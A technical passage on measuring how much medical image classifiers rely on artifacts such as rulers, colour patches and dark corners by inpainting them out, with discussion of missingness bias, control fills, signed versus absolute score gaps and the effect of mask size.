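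There is more evidence from medical imaging, but none of it isolates the fill. *The K-Space Signature* (2026) used power spectra to distinguish real medical scans from fully synthetic ones, with an AUC above 0.99. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used ten image editors to add or remove signs of disease in chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. Its detector classified 99.2 percent of the test images correctly, and 93.9 percent when four of the editors were left out of its training. Medical edits clearly leave traces, but the study doesn't separate those inside the edited region from those elsewhere.

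A forgery detector is trained to find such traces, but a diagnostic classifier is trained to find disease and may not respond to them. *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography* (2026) suggests that the effect on a diagnostic classifier depends on how the image is processed. It reconstructed regions of mammograms and measured how well a classifier still separated benign from malignant masses. Two accurate autoencoders changed the AUC by no more than 0.005. A diffusion method that added noise to each region and then redrew it lowered the AUC by 0.342, to 0.461. The diffusion method changed the content of the masses as well as their noise, so this result doesn't show how the classifier would react to a smooth fill on healthy tissue. The autoencoder results show that a diagnostic classifier can tolerate some reconstruction, although Corvi2023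 reacts strongly to it.

Resizing may weaken the traces further. Many classifiers receive images of 224 by 224 pixels, as in the study by Megahed and colleagues. If the original is 1,120 pixels wide, each new pixel replaces a block of 5 by 5, and the smaller image can't represent frequencies above 0.1 cycles per original pixel. DiffusionPrint found its differences between 0.2 and 0.5, entirely above that limit. If the original is only 256 pixels wide, the limit is about 0.44, and roughly four fifths of the range remains. Some fast resizing functions skip the necessary smoothing, which makes fine differences reappear as coarser patterns.

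A blurring test from the Inpainting Exchange study gives a rough idea of the effect. Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, which removes almost everything above 0.2 cycles per pixel, reduced the share of standard inpaintings flagged by the Corvi2023 detector from 89 to 54 percent. Larger-scale errors, such as a missing pigment line or a patch of skin in the wrong colour, are even more likely to survive resizing.

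## Whether the classifier reacts to the fill

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* found that software can detect many inpainted images, partly through changes outside the mask. But only the frozen diagnostic classifier's own scores can show whether it reacts to the fill, because it may ignore traces that a detector picks up, or react to a fill that a detector misses. For example, if an inpainter draws a realistic dark spot where a ruler covered plain skin, a detector may miss the edit, yet the malignancy score can rise.

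### Crude fills and missingness bias

The reaction is easiest to see with crude fills. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures in 1,000 classes. They gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it. Blacking out a random half of each picture shifted the network's answers towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with only a quarter blacked out, most of the answers that changed had nothing to do with the picture's content.

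Jain and colleagues use the term *missingness bias* for a change in a classifier's output caused by how a region was blanked out rather than by the loss of its content. In their tests, the network changed its answers quickly even when they blacked out the least important squares of the image first. Filling the squares with the average colour, a random colour or random noise gave similar results. Blur caused less bias but left the hidden objects partly recognisable. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, showed the same bias.

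In medical images, the bias can push a classifier toward a particular diagnosis. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out parts of brain scans and found that their classifier's answers shifted from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumor was still visible. The shift persisted when they left the central squares, where tumors are most likely, uncovered. A skin cancer classifier with a similar bias would give a lower malignancy score after someone blacked out a ruler, and a researcher could mistake that drop for evidence that the classifier relies on the ruler.

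### Removing a region without filling it

Some classifiers can process an image with a piece missing, so they can be tested without a fill. Sridhar and colleagues' classifier was a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into squares and converts each one into a list of numbers called a token. A common version divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 14 rows of 14 squares, or 196 tokens. Each token also includes its square's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so a researcher can delete those that contain the artifact and run the rest through the unchanged network.

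Jain and colleagues compared this token dropping with blacking out. When they dropped the tokens for half of each picture, the transformer's predictions remained spread almost evenly over the classes, and when a prediction changed, the new one was usually still related to the picture. The transformer did less well when they blacked out squares instead, but still better than ResNet-50. In a test that resembles artifact removal, they removed people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks still identified the same other objects. The transformer's predictions changed less than ResNet-50's.

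Token dropping is imprecise for thin artifacts. Jain and colleagues drop every token that the unwanted region touches. A vertical hair 4 pixels wide covers 1.8 percent of a 224-pixel image, but it touches at least 14 tokens, or 7.1 percent. A hair of the same width running from corner to corner touches 40 tokens, a fifth of the image. If the hair crosses a mole, dropping those tokens also removes much of the evidence about the mole.

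Layer masking works on individual pixels and suits convolutional networks. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi pass the mask through the network with the image. Before each filter is applied, the method pads the edge of the hole with averages of the neighbouring visible values to avoid a sharp black border. The padding is only about as wide as the filter. After each layer, the method keeps every output that depends on at least one visible input and sets the others to zero. Near the end, where the network would normally average over the whole image, it averages over only the visible part.

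Balasubramanian and Feizi removed more and more of each ImageNet picture and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over all the amounts removed.

| Treatment of the removed squares | Random squares first | Most important squares first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

Removing the most important squares of an image should harm a classifier's predictions more than removing random ones. When the removed squares were filled with black or grey, removing random ones did more harm, because scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword. The classifier therefore reacted more strongly to the fill than to losing the most useful content. With layer masking, removing the most important squares did more harm, as expected.

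Neither method reproduces the artifact effect exactly. A photograph taken without the ruler would show clean skin, which may be evidence for a benign diagnosis, whereas a classifier with missing tokens gets no information about that area. For a ruler on plain skin far from the mole, this difference should be small. If inpainting gives a gap of 0.12 and token dropping gives 0.11 (invented numbers), the fill probably accounts for little of the gap. If the two results are far apart, at least one is misleading, and the researcher needs another control to find out which. Both methods require access to the inside of the network, so they don't work for a classifier that is available only as an online service.

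In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) search for shortcuts by token dropping, deleting one token at a time and recording its influence. A token's influence is the score for the correct class with all 196 tokens minus the score without that token. They then divide the largest influence outside a box around the object by the largest influence inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential token lies outside the box.

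In some ImageNet pictures, the most influential tokens lay on a watermark. For correctly classified pictures, the average ratio was 0.64 for a transformer trained on labelled images and 0.35 for one of the same design trained with DINO, which needs no labels. In mammograms, some high ratios came from fatty tissue outside the breast. Kang and colleagues have not validated the ratios against images with known shortcuts, and a high ratio can also result from a badly drawn box or a tiny object.

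Deleting one token at a time can also miss a large artifact. If a ruler covers ten tokens, deleting one leaves nine that still show the ruler, so each token may seem to have almost no influence. To test the influence of a known ruler, it's better to delete all ten tokens at once and compare the result with deleting ten tokens of plain skin instead.

### Erasing colour patches from benign images

Nauta and colleagues tested how a skin classifier reacts to realistic fills. They used 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Coloured patches, used for colour calibration, appeared in 46 percent of the benign images and none of the malignant ones, so a classifier could learn that a patch always means "benign".

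The classifier was a VGG16 network already trained on everyday photographs. The researchers trained only its final layers on 80 percent of the skin images and kept the rest for testing. They classified an image as malignant if its malignancy score exceeded 0.4, a low threshold chosen to catch more cancers.

The inpainter was a neural network first trained on celebrity faces. Nauta and colleagues trained it further on skin images without patches, so it would learn to draw only skin. Their masks came from an earlier study and sometimes left part of a patch uncovered, so they dilated them with a 9-by-9-pixel ellipse.

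They then erased the patches from the benign test images. The malignancy score rose for 99.7 percent of the images, by 0.268 on average, and 21.1 percent of the images crossed the threshold for being labeled malignant. Specificity, the share of benign images that the classifier labels benign, fell from 0.999 to 0.788. In the notation used earlier, the average measured gap is about −0.27, which is negative because the score is higher after the removal.

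These figures alone don't rule out a reaction to the fill. If this classifier tended to mistake inpainted skin for a malignant lesion, the scores would also have risen.

### Control fills on images without patches

To check whether the classifier reacts to the fill itself, Nauta and colleagues made control fills in the test images that had never contained a patch. They used the same network to inpaint random ellipses near the edges, shaped roughly like real patches. Most scores hardly changed, and the rest tended to fall.

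| Edit | Test images | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch erased | Benign, with patch | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.788 |
| Control fill | Benign, without patch | Specificity | 0.537 | 0.559 |
| Control fill | Malignant | Sensitivity | 0.902 | 0.870 |

The control fills lowered sensitivity, the share of malignant images that the classifier labels malignant, and raised specificity, the share of benign images that it labels benign. After the fills, the classifier labeled a net of about 16 more of the test set's 492 malignant images as benign, and a net of about 45 more of the roughly 2,000 benign images without patches.

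The control fills therefore moved the scores in the opposite direction from erasing the patches. If the fills over real patches had the same effect as the control fills, the measured gap of 0.268 slightly understates the patches' influence on the classifier. This is stronger evidence that the classifier relies on the patches than a small control effect in the same direction would be.

A small fraction of the control fills lowered the score by 0.2 or more. Nauta and colleagues inspected these images. In many of them, the ellipse covered part of the lesion, so the fill had changed evidence for the diagnosis. In a few, it covered ruler markings. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions, so the classifier may be using them as a second shortcut. The researchers found no visible explanation for the remaining images and suggest that the classifier may be unstable on such images.

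The first two groups don't belong in an estimate of the reaction to inpainting. A control fill that erases a ruler measures the effect of the ruler, and one that covers a lesion measures the loss of diagnostic tissue. Both lowered the score here, so the reaction to filled plain skin is probably even weaker than it appears in the table. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking that each control mask lies on plain skin. They need to do this before running the classifier, because discarding images after seeing a large change in score would make any inpainter look harmless.

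Nauta and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, pasting patches into 361 malignant images. The classifier recognised 320 of the cancers before and only 69 after, so sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Because the patches might have covered something important, the researchers ran a further control in which they inpainted exactly the same areas in the original images. This did not produce the large drops in score, so the drops had been caused by the patches themselves and not by the loss of the skin under them.

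This experiment also provides good control fills, because the masks have the exact shapes of real patches but the images contain no patch. The classifier responded weakly, which shows that filling a patch-shaped area does not by itself change the score much, at least for malignant lesions.

### Why specificity stayed high after the removal

Erasing the patches lowered specificity to 0.788, but specificity was only 0.537 on benign images that had never contained a patch. If the two groups differed only in their patches, perfect removal would have made the two figures equal.

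The most likely explanation is that the images with patches show easier cases. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may occur more often beside clearly benign lesions. If so, the classifier could recognise most of these lesions without the patch. It might rely more on the patch in harder cases, so the figure of 21.1 percent of images crossing the threshold may not apply to other collections.

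A fill that looks benign would also keep specificity high. The control fills did raise specificity, but by only 2.2 percentage points, while the difference to explain is 25.1 points. The comparison is rough because a change in specificity depends on how many images score close to the threshold. If many of the erased images scored just above 0.4, a small shift towards benign would have relabelled more of them than it did in the control group.

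Remnants of the patches could have the same effect. If the dilated masks still missed a coloured rim, the classifier may have kept using it. Control fills can't reveal this problem, because those images have no patch to leave a rim.

Further tests could separate these explanations. Dermatologists could rate how obviously benign the lesions in both groups are, with the patches hidden. Researchers could also repeat the removals with a different inpainter and with wider masks. If specificity stayed near 0.79 each time, easier cases would be the best explanation. Nauta and colleagues later retrained the classifier on inpainted images, but a retrained classifier may learn to recognise the fills, so its results can't show how the original classifier behaved.

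Images with patches also raise the overall specificity, which was 0.750 for the full test set, because they make up nearly half of the benign cases and the classifier was almost always right on them. Without them, specificity is 0.537, and a hospital that doesn't use colour patches should expect a figure closer to that.

### Subtracting the control gap

Control fills can also correct the size of the measured gap. For each contaminated image, the measured gap is the artifact effect plus the fill error. Averages add up in the same way. If G is the average measured gap, A the average artifact effect and E the average fill error, then

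G = A + E

In a control image, the unedited picture is already the true photograph without the artifact. The artifact effect is zero, and the whole gap is fill error. Let C be the average gap of the control fills. Subtracting it gives

G − C = A + (E − C)

If the fills have the same average effect in both groups, then E equals C, the bracketed term is zero, and the result is the average artifact effect.

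In an invented example, a researcher erases rulers from 200 photographs, and the malignancy score falls by 0.12 on average. Control fills on 200 photographs without rulers lower it by 0.05. The corrected estimate is

0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07

The ruler accounts for a little over half of the measured gap. Suppose that the individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.15 for the removals and 0.10 for the controls. The standard error of the difference is

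√(0.15²/200 + 0.10²/200) = 0.013

so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.045 to 0.095. The signs have to stay in the calculation. If the control fills had raised the score by 0.05, C would be −0.05 and the estimate would be 0.17.

The correction assumes that both groups were filled by the same inpainter with the same settings, including pixel restoration and file format. It also assumes that the masks match, above all in size, and that the fills cover similar tissue, because an inpainter that draws plain skin well may fail on a pigment network. If the rulers lie beside moles, control fills in the empty corners of photographs would underestimate the fill error.

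The images should also have similar scores. Classifiers usually compute a number called a logit and convert it into a probability p, with

logit = ln(p/(1 − p))

Suppose a fill always lowers the logit by 0.4. A score of 0.50 then drops to 0.40, but a score of 0.05 drops only to 0.034. The same reaction looks about six times as large in the first image. Controls with middling scores would therefore give too large a correction for removals from images that the classifier scores as almost certainly benign. Calculating the gaps in logits rather than scores reduces this problem.

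As a control, the researcher can fill part of a photograph that has no ruler, but such photographs come from other patients, whose lesions may be easier or harder to classify. Alternatively, the researcher can leave the ruler in the original photograph and fill an equal area of plain skin elsewhere in it. This keeps the patient, camera and lighting the same, but the ruler may already have pushed the score so close to 1 that the fill can hardly change it. Results that agree across both controls are more convincing than either alone.

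The method of Sridhar and colleagues is a more flexible version of this correction. It takes the classifier's logits z for a masked image and replaces them with

Wz + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. Subtracting a fixed amount from every logit corresponds to changing only b. The method fits W and b on pairs of clean and masked images, so that the corrected output for the masked image matches the classifier's answer for the clean one. Because missingness bias varies with the share of the image that is masked, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share. In their experiments, this often reduced the bias more than retraining the network or modifying a transformer to ignore the masked squares.

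For a removal test, the pairs must come from control images. If they came from photographs with and without the ruler, the method would treat the ruler's influence as bias and remove it.

Such a correction cannot repair individual images when the fill changes them unpredictably. In Matsuoka and colleagues' bone-age study, the edited hand X-rays made the children look 28.41 months too old on average. The researchers fitted a straight line to remove this bias, but the average error was still 19.55 months, three times the error for the unedited X-rays. A second classifier, which identified the child's sex, mistook 85 girls for boys after the edits, compared with 12 before.

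Subtraction also misses errors that occur only when there is an artifact to remove, such as a mask that leaves the artifact's rim uncovered, so the edited images still need checking by eye.

### Why absolute gaps mislead

Many studies report the average absolute gap, which ignores whether the score rose or fell. This average is well above zero even when the artifact has no effect. Suppose that the fill changes each score at random, and that the changes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The average absolute change is

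2 ∫₀^∞ g · [1/(σ√(2π))] · exp(−g²/(2σ²)) dg

The factor of 2 is there because positive and negative changes contribute equally. The integral of g · exp(−g²/(2σ²)) from zero to infinity is σ², so the result is

2σ²/(σ√(2π)) = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

With a standard deviation of 0.10, the average absolute gap is about 0.08, even though the artifact has no influence. Adding images does not reduce this average. With 400 images, the signed average would lie within about 0.01 of zero in 95 percent of experiments, while the absolute average would stay near 0.08.

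Subtracting the average absolute gap for the control fills doesn't solve the problem either. If the artifact raises every score by 0.05 and the noise is the same as before, the average absolute gap is about 0.090. Subtracting the controls' 0.080 leaves 0.010, a fifth of the true effect. The signed average gives the correct 0.05.

Signed averages have a weakness of their own. If an artifact raises the score in half of the images and lowers it equally in the other half, the signed average is zero. Squared gaps can reveal such an effect. As long as the fill error averages zero and is unrelated to the artifact effect,

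average of squared gaps = average of squared artifact effects + average of squared fill errors

and control fills provide an estimate of the last term. For an artifact that changes every score by 0.05 in either direction, with the same noise, the averages are 0.0125 for the removals and 0.0100 for the controls. The difference is 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control for this kind of noise. The researchers erased objects from everyday photographs and asked eight vision-language models questions about the pictures. They measured the change as half the sum of the absolute differences between the answer probabilities, which can't be negative. For the control, they told the same editor to reproduce the picture without removing anything. Removing an object shifted the probabilities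 more than reproduction alone did. The control measures the models' reaction to a reprocessed picture, but it may underestimate their reaction to newly drawn background, because the editor had no hole to fill.

Another simple check is whether the individual scores change in the same direction. Random fill errors that average zero would raise about half of the scores and lower the other half. When Nauta and colleagues removed patches, 99.7 percent of the scores moved the same way, so such errors can't explain the average change of 0.268.

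## How the size and shape of the mask bias the gap

Erasing a hair may replace 1 percent of a skin photograph, while erasing dark corners may replace half of it. *Mask coverage*, the share of the image the mask covers, affects the fill error, so two artifacts with the same influence on a classifier can have different measured gaps. The error also depends on the mask's shape, and differs between a long thin mask and a compact one of equal area.

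### What grows with the mask

A larger mask usually replaces more real tissue. A mask that fit an opaque ruler exactly would replace no visible skin, but most masks include a margin, which contains more skin when the mask has a longer edge. Suppose the ruler raises the malignancy score, so the gap is positive. If the replaced skin showed signs of melanoma, the score falls further after the edit and the gap is too large. If it showed signs of a harmless mole, the gap is too small.

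The fill also becomes less certain, because the middle of a large hole is far from any known pixel. Take a single row of pixels in which the correlation between two pixels falls by a factor r with every step. If the nearest known pixels lie d steps away on either side, the best linear estimate of a missing pixel leaves this share of its variance unexplained:

(1 − r²ᵈ)/(1 + r²ᵈ)

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday pictures. At that correlation, the pixels around a hole leave 23 percent of the variance unexplained at its middle if the hole is 3 pixels wide, and 98 percent if it is 39 pixels wide. The resulting inpainting errors can raise or lower the classifier's score. If the inpainter is unbiased, they mostly cancel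 when signed score changes are averaged, but not when absolute changes are.

A larger mask puts more generated texture in the image. Many convolutional networks average their features over the whole image before computing the scores. If the smoothness of a fill changes a local feature by δ, a mask that covers a fraction c of the image changes the average by cδ, which is 0.04δ at 4 percent coverage and 0.4δ at 40 percent. This error tends to have the same direction in every photograph, so averaging over photographs doesn't remove it. It would raise the gap if the classifier associates smooth skin with harmless moles, because the malignancy score would fall, and lower the gap if the classifier has the opposite association.

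A larger mask also has a longer edge, so any visible seam is longer. The classifier may still respond to a seam that traces the outline of an erased ruler as it would to the ruler, which lowers the gap. But a seam across a mole can break up a feature the classifier uses to recognise melanoma, which raises the gap.

### A hair and a patch of equal area

The table compares a straight hair mask with a square mask that covers the same number of pixels.

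| | Hair, 4 × 900 pixels | Square, 60 × 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Area in pixels | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Length of the edge | 1,808 | 240 |
| Greatest distance to a known pixel | 2 | 30 |
| Area after dilation by one pixel on each side | 5,412 | 3,844 |
| Smallest area on a latent grid of 8 × 8 pixel cells | 7,232 | 4,096 |

The hair mask has 7.5 times as much edge as the square, so seams and margins matter more. A single dilation enlarges the hair mask by half but the square by only 7 percent, and a latent inpainter has to replace at least twice the area of the hair. The fill is much more reliable for the hair mask, since every missing pixel is at most 2 pixels from a known one. The square could cover all of a dark dot 50 pixels wide, while the hair mask would cover only a narrow strip of it.

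Dividing a mask into many small pieces can also make the inpainting worse. *What Shape Is Optimal for Masks in Text Removal?* (2025) optimised masks for erasing text from images and found that they should be somewhat larger than the text, although quality seemed to fall once the scale factor exceeded 1.45. Its explanation is that a finely divided mask makes a continuous fill harder and can leave marks. A researcher removing a ruler can mask each tick mark separately or cover the whole row. Separate masks preserve more skin, but they leave many regularly spaced seams that resemble the tick marks.

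### How coverage affects detection

The Inpainting Exchange experiment measured how a detector's response changes with how much of the image is inpainted. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* reports how often the detector B-Free flagged standard inpaintings as fake, and how often it flagged copies with the original pixels restored outside the mask.

| Mask coverage | Standard inpainting | Original background restored | Difference in percentage points |
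|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 0.95 | 0.51 | 44 |
| 10–20% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 33 |
| 20–40% | 0.995 | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| Over 40% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1 |

Each pair of images has the same fill, so the difference of 44 points at the smallest masks comes from the background. A researcher who erases a hair with a latent inpainter and forgets to restore the original pixels outside the mask may measure mostly the effect of the altered background. The difference shrinks with large masks, both because the fill alone gives the detector enough evidence and because the standard images were already close to the maximum of 1.

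The paper describes the rate of 0.51 as chance level, but B-Free flagged only about 2 percent of real photographs. So even a fill that covers less than 5 percent of an image can strongly affect a sensitive network's output. Across the restored images, mask area had a rank correlation of 0.58 with whether B-Free flagged the image. For the standard images, fine detail in the original photograph's background predicted flagging, with a correlation of 0.44.

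Mask size doesn't predict how much the autoencoder damages the background. Masks covered about 6 percent of the image area in the indoor scenes and 10 percent in the faces, yet the background changed more in the indoor scenes, which contain more fine detail.

B-Free is a forgery detector, so a diagnostic classifier still needs its own measurements at different levels of coverage.

### Dark corners

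Dark corners are a good test of large masks. A dermoscope has a round lens, so at low zoom the camera also records the black area around the lit circle. Pewton and Yap (2022), in *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset*, found dark corners in 2,631 of 9,810 skin images. They group the corners by how much of the image they cover: less than 1 percent, small (1 to 24 percent), medium (25 to 49 percent) and large (50 percent or more). Their examples of small, medium and large corners cover 7, 25 and 50 percent.

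In *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on images without dark corners. They then tested it on 4,124 images with dark corners, half of them showing melanomas, before and after removing the corners with Navier–Stokes or Telea inpainting.

| Corner size | Specificity: original | Navier–Stokes | Telea | Sensitivity: original | Navier–Stokes | Telea |
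|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Small | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Medium | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Large | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

With large corners in place, the classifier labeled almost every image as melanoma. Removing them raised specificity by 42 or 49 percentage points and lowered sensitivity by 18 or 27. The classifier also became better at ranking melanomas above other lesions, with the AUC rising from 0.58 to 0.67 or 0.68. Removing small corners barely changed the results.

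The classifier's training images had no dark corners, so it can't have learned them as a shortcut. Pewton and colleagues note that melanomas are often dark brown or black, and a large black area may look like one. They also cite an earlier test of a commercial skin classifier, in which large corners significantly lowered specificity while small and medium ones made little difference. So part of the gap's increase with size is probably a real effect of the artifact.

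The two inpainters' results are evidence that fill error also grows with mask size. Both inpainters worked on the same photographs, so any difference between their results must come from the fill. Their specificities differed by 0, 4 and 7 points for small, medium and large corners, and their sensitivities by 1, 2 and 9 points. These differences don't measure how far either fill was from the true photograph, because both fills could share the same error.

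A preprint of the study (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2023) also gives results for a classifier trained on images with realistic artificial corners. Removing large corners had the opposite effect on this classifier. With Navier–Stokes, its specificity fell from 0.80 to 0.58 and its sensitivity rose from 0.39 to 0.60. With Telea, specificity fell to 0.70 and sensitivity rose to 0.49. A fill that always pushed scores towards "benign" could not explain both results. The two inpainting methods again differed most on large corners, by 12 points in specificity and 11 in sensitivity.

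The later study used Pewton and Yap's removal method. Where it can, this method crops medium and large corners around the lit circle, enlarges the remaining picture with a neural network, and inpaints only what is left of the corners. A centred circle that fills half of a square picture has a diameter of 0.80 of the picture's width. Cropping to the circle and resizing to the original width enlarges everything by a factor of 1.25 and leaves corners that cover 1 − π/4, or about 21 percent, of the new picture. The change in the score therefore combines the effects of removing the corners, enlarging the lesion, and resampling the image. To separate these effects, a researcher could crop and enlarge clean photographs in the same way, with and without a corner-shaped fill.

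### Limiting the size of the fill

One way to avoid poor large fills is to limit the size of the objects removed. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased objects from everyday photographs to test how much image classifiers depend on the objects around their target. They removed only objects that covered less than 30 percent of the image, because with larger ones the inpainter had to generate most of the picture. In a second experiment, on networks that label every pixel, they also did not remove roads, skies or fields.

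In 34 percent of cases, the classifier gave a higher score to a picture with the target erased than to one that still contained the target but lacked some other object. In one photograph, the score for "keyboard" was 4.67 without the keyboard and 1.99 with the keyboard but without the monitors.

Shetty and colleagues added photographs with objects erased to the training data of a pixel-labeling network. When they chose the objects at random, the average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 0.377 to 0.320. The overlap was 0.379 when they favoured small objects. They attribute the drop to erasing large objects such as beds, sofas and mountains, which leaves large areas to fill.

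They also argue that the fills did not cause the effects they measured in pixel labeling. Removing a car changed the labeling of roads in 21 percent of cases and of sidewalks in 22 percent, but most combinations of removed object and labeled class showed little effect. A general reaction to inpainting would have affected all of them. This check is useful, but the removed objects differed in size, and a reaction limited to large fills would also affect only some objects. Erasing unrelated objects about the size of the cars would test directly for such a reaction.

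The 30 percent limit is a practical choice, and a fill of 25 percent may still bias the gap. The limit also restricts the conclusions to smaller objects. If it were applied to dark corners, it would exclude every image in which they cover half the picture, where they matter most.

### Similarity scores that hide a bad fill

Like PSNR, whole-image similarity scores make small fills look better than they are. Suppose that a mask covers 4 percent of an image, and that the similarity to the true photograph is 0.40 inside the mask and 1 outside. The average is

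0.04 × 0.40 + 0.96 × 1 = 0.976

which looks excellent. A much better fill, with a similarity of 0.90 inside a mask that covers 40 percent, would score only 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.96.

Pewton and Yap added black corners to clean skin images and measured the structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals. When the corners covered less than 1 percent of the image, the SSIM was 0.9966 with the corners still in place. This was higher than the scores after inpainting small, medium or large corners, which ranged from 0.954 to 0.984.

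If the coverage c and the whole-image similarity S are known, and the pixels outside the mask are unchanged, the similarity inside the mask is approximately

1 − (1 − S)/c

In the first example, this gives 1 − 0.024/0.04 = 0.40. The result is approximate for SSIM because some of its comparison windows cross the mask's edge. Calculating the score only inside the mask avoids the problem, and reporting it separately for small and large masks shows where the inpainter fails.

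### Information in the shape of the mask

A mask can reveal an image's class even after every pixel under it is removed. Rong and colleagues analysed this problem in tests of explanation methods, which mark the pixels that matter most to a classifier. In one such test, researchers remove the marked pixels, train a new classifier on the altered images and measure how far its accuracy falls.

Let C be the label, M the mask and x' the altered image. The mutual information I(x'; C) is the amount of information, in bits, that the image gives about the label. A vertical bar means that something is already known, so I(C; x' | M) is what the image adds for someone who already has the mask. Rong and colleagues show that

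I(x'; C) = I(C; x' | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x')

The first term on the right is the feature information, which comes from the pixels and is what the test should measure. The second is the mask information, which comes from the mask alone. The last term, called the mitigator, is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known. It is zero if the mask can be inferred from that image.

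Their example is the task of deciding whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so the hole is on the same side as the object was. If both sides are equally likely, the mask contains 1 bit of information about the label. Suppose that the rest of the picture contains none. With a grey fill, anyone can see where the mask was, and the equation gives

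0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit

A new classifier can learn to answer perfectly from the position of the grey area. If the fill is invisible, the mask would still add its full bit, and the result is

0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a network given only the masks reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full images. When Rong and colleagues filled the removed pixels with one fixed colour, a small network could identify those pixels almost without error.

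They then tried a fill that is harder to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. Removing the most important pixels first should rank explanation methods in a similar order to removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with the fixed colour and retraining, and 0.61 with the new fill.

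The 80 percent figure doesn't apply to a removal test. A retrained classifier can learn to predict "left" from a hole on the left, but a frozen classifier has had no edited images to learn from. It can still react to a shape it learned in its original training, as when ResNet-50 labeled partly blacked-out photographs "maze" in tests by Jain and colleagues. A grey hole in the shape of a dog still has a dog's outline, and Balasubramanian and Feizi showed that a mask's outline can reveal the class of the hidden object and so distort estimates of what a network relies on.

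Inpainting a ruler in a skin photograph can leave a smooth strip with straight parallel edges. This strip may keep some of the ruler's effect on the classifier, which makes the measured gap too small. If inpainting a ruler-shaped area of clean skin as a control raises the malignancy score, the classifier may be responding to the outline. A mask with an irregular edge would hide the outline better, but it would also cover more skin.

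Rankings of explanation methods on frozen and retrained classifiers also agreed more closely when the fill was less visible. For the two removal orders, the correlations between frozen and retrained rankings were 0.15 and 0.09 with the fixed colour, and 0.84 and 0.94 with the neighbour-based fill.

### When one group has larger masks

Coverage confounds comparisons between groups whose artifacts differ in size. If dermatologists use longer rulers for malignant lesions, the inpainted areas in those photographs are larger. The measured gap can then be larger too, even if the classifier relies equally on rulers in both groups.

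Dark corners tend to be larger in melanoma images than in other images. Pewton and Yap found dark corners in 2,062 melanoma images and 569 others. The corners were medium or large in 44 percent of these melanoma images and 35 percent of the others.

Mask size can also bias comparisons between inpainters. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini et al., 2025) combined several collections of inpainted photographs to test detectors. The masks covered an average of 56.4 percent of the image for the inpainter LaMa and 5.5 percent for Adobe Firefly. If a detector found LaMa's edits more easily, the larger masks could be the reason.

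### Correcting for coverage

The best correction is to take each mask from a contaminated photograph, place it over a clean photograph with the same diagnosis, at a similar distance from the lesion, and inpaint that region as a control. This matches the real mask's area, edge length and outline, which a random rectangle of equal area would not.

Suppose a researcher erases rulers from 200 malignant and 200 benign images. The average gap is 0.111 for malignant images and 0.076 for benign ones, so the classifier seems to rely on rulers about one and a half times as much in malignant images. The next table divides the same invented data into coverage bands, and within each band the two groups have the same average gap.

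| Coverage band | Average coverage | Malignant images | Benign images | Gap after removal | Gap of control fills | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 2% | 20 | 120 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 5–10% | 8% | 60 | 60 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 10–20% | 16% | 120 | 20 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The ruler changes the score by 0.05 in every band. The malignant average is higher only because 120 of the malignant images have large masks, compared with 20 of the benign ones. Control fills with matched masks average 0.061 for the malignant group and 0.026 for the benign group, and subtracting these from each group's average leaves 0.05 for both. If the researcher had used the benign group's controls for both groups, the malignant estimate would have been 0.085.

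Reporting results by band also prevents a few large masks from dominating an average. But some bands contain few images. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 20 images has a standard error of 0.034, which is too large to measure an effect of 0.05 well.

Regression uses all the images at once. A straight line through the three removal gaps is

gap = 0.05 + 0.005c

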